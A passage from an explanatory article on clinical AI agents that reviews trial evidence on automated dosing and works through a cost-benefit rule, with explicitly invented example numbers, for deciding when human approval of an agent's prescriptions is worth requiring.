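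This large difference mostly shows that frequent adjustment works better than infrequent adjustment. A nurse who phoned every three days might have done as well. The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare harm. Even if none of 16 patients has a severe episode of low blood sugar, the true risk could be as high as 17%. The assistant ran on an Amazon Alexa speaker in 2021 and 2022, so it was an earlier form of the technology than the product the FDA cleared in 2025. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, co-authored the trial's paper.

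A larger trial of a different product also supports automatic dosing within limits. In 2019 Bergenstal and colleagues gave 181 people with type 2 diabetes the same support from health professionals, and about half of them also received a device that calculated their insulin doses. After six months, average HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar over the past few months) had fallen by 1.0 percentage points with the device and 0.3 without it. The device used no language model, so the trial did not test whether an agent can safely hold the conversation.

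### Where trials support the limits

Most of the other recommendations are based on expert judgement. Miura and colleagues wrote an opinion article, Dinc and Ardic a viewpoint, and the nephrology roadmap is a narrative review without a systematic search. None of these papers tested whether patients do better when clinics follow its proposed tiers. The AMA's four questions have not been tested this way either.

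Some of these proposals forbid the kind of automation that trials support best. Miura and colleagues require a prescriber's review for every change of medicine, which would rule out UpDoc. Dinc and Ardic require consent for each change of warfarin dose. In a trial of more than 13,000 patients, Poller and colleagues (2008) compared computer-assisted dosing of warfarin and similar drugs with dosing by staff. At most centres, computer-assisted dosing kept patients' clotting in the target range for more of the time. Bleeding and clotting events were also somewhat less common, but that difference could have been due to chance. The computer assisted staff rather than replacing them, so the trial doesn't prove that consent is unnecessary, but it does suggest that "medication change" is too broad a category for a fixed rule.

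The safeguards need different kinds of evidence. An agent without access to the prescribing system can't prescribe, and no trial is needed to show that. But whether a potassium result should expire after six months or twelve is a clinical question, and the wrong limit could harm patients by delaying their tablets.

Public insurers may help produce some of this evidence. ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid wants staged adoption, continuous monitoring and payment based on patients' outcomes. It also discusses testing the competence of certain AI devices and faster routes to market for lower-risk decision support. Routine data could show that an agent is getting worse, but randomised trials would be needed to show whether prior approval protects patients.

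### When is approval worth requiring?

Until such trials exist, a clinic can estimate whether prior approval does more good than harm. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the share of errors a reviewer catches, and *h* the average harm from an error. Let *c* be the average harm that review itself causes per case, through delay and wrongly rejected actions. (In the earlier comparison of reviewers' errors, *c* stood for the share caught.) Review is worth requiring when

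*e* × *d* × *h* > *c*.

The left side is the harm that review prevents in an average case.

The example below compares an acne cream with an anticoagulant, or blood thinner. All the values are invented. One point of harm equals one extra day of untreated acne.

| | Acne cream | Anticoagulant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *e* | 4% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught, *d* | 50% | 50% |
| Harm per error, *h* | 5 points | 1,000 points |
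| Harm prevented per case, *e* × *d* × *h* | 0.1 points | 5 points |
| Harm from review per case, *c* | 0.3 points | 2 points |
| Require approval? | No | Yes |

The agent makes four times as many mistakes with the cream as with the anticoagulant, but approval is worth requiring only for the anticoagulant. For the cream, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 0.2 points of harm per case, while the delay would cause 0.3. A clinician could instead review the cream cases the next morning. This causes no delay and would still prevent most of the harm, because skin irritation usually builds up over days.

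For the anticoagulant, approval is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than 20% of the errors. If a test with planted errors shows that they catch only 15%, approval does slightly more harm than good. That doesn't justify letting the agent act alone, because without review it would cause an average of 10 points of harm per case. The clinic would need better reviewers or tighter limits, or it would have to do without the agent. The rule covers only whether review helps, so it can't be used to decide whether to use the agent at all.

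A single value of *d* can also hide a type of error that reviewers rarely catch. Suppose the anticoagulant errors consist of wrong doses in 0.6% of cases, of which reviewers catch 75%, and missing kidney tests in 0.4%, of which they catch 12.5%. Reviewers still catch 50% of the errors overall, but review prevents 4.5 of the 6 points of harm from wrong doses and only 0.5 of the 4 points from missing tests. A hard stop that blocks the prescription until a recent kidney result is on file would prevent far more of the harm from missing tests, though approval would still be worth requiring for the doses.

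With these values, the clinic could stop requiring approval for the anticoagulant once the error rate fell below 0.4%. By the same calculation as for Utah's pilots, the clinic would need about 750 consecutive cases without an error to be 95% confident of such a rate, and someone who can recognise an error would have to judge the cases. The clinic would have to restart the count after any major change to the model.

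Delay can reverse the result. If a patient has a new clot in the lung and the only reviewer is six hours away, *c* might rise from 2 points to 20, and waiting would then be more dangerous than the agent's errors. The clinic could arrange for an on-call doctor to answer within minutes, or let the agent order the first dose but require approval for the second.

The values also differ between patients who need the same drug. Some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, so the harm from an error might be 100 points for a pregnant patient instead of 5. Reviewing prescriptions for pregnant patients would then prevent 2 points of harm per case and cause 0.3. The clinic should let the agent prescribe such a cream without review for most adults and send every pregnant patient to a clinician.
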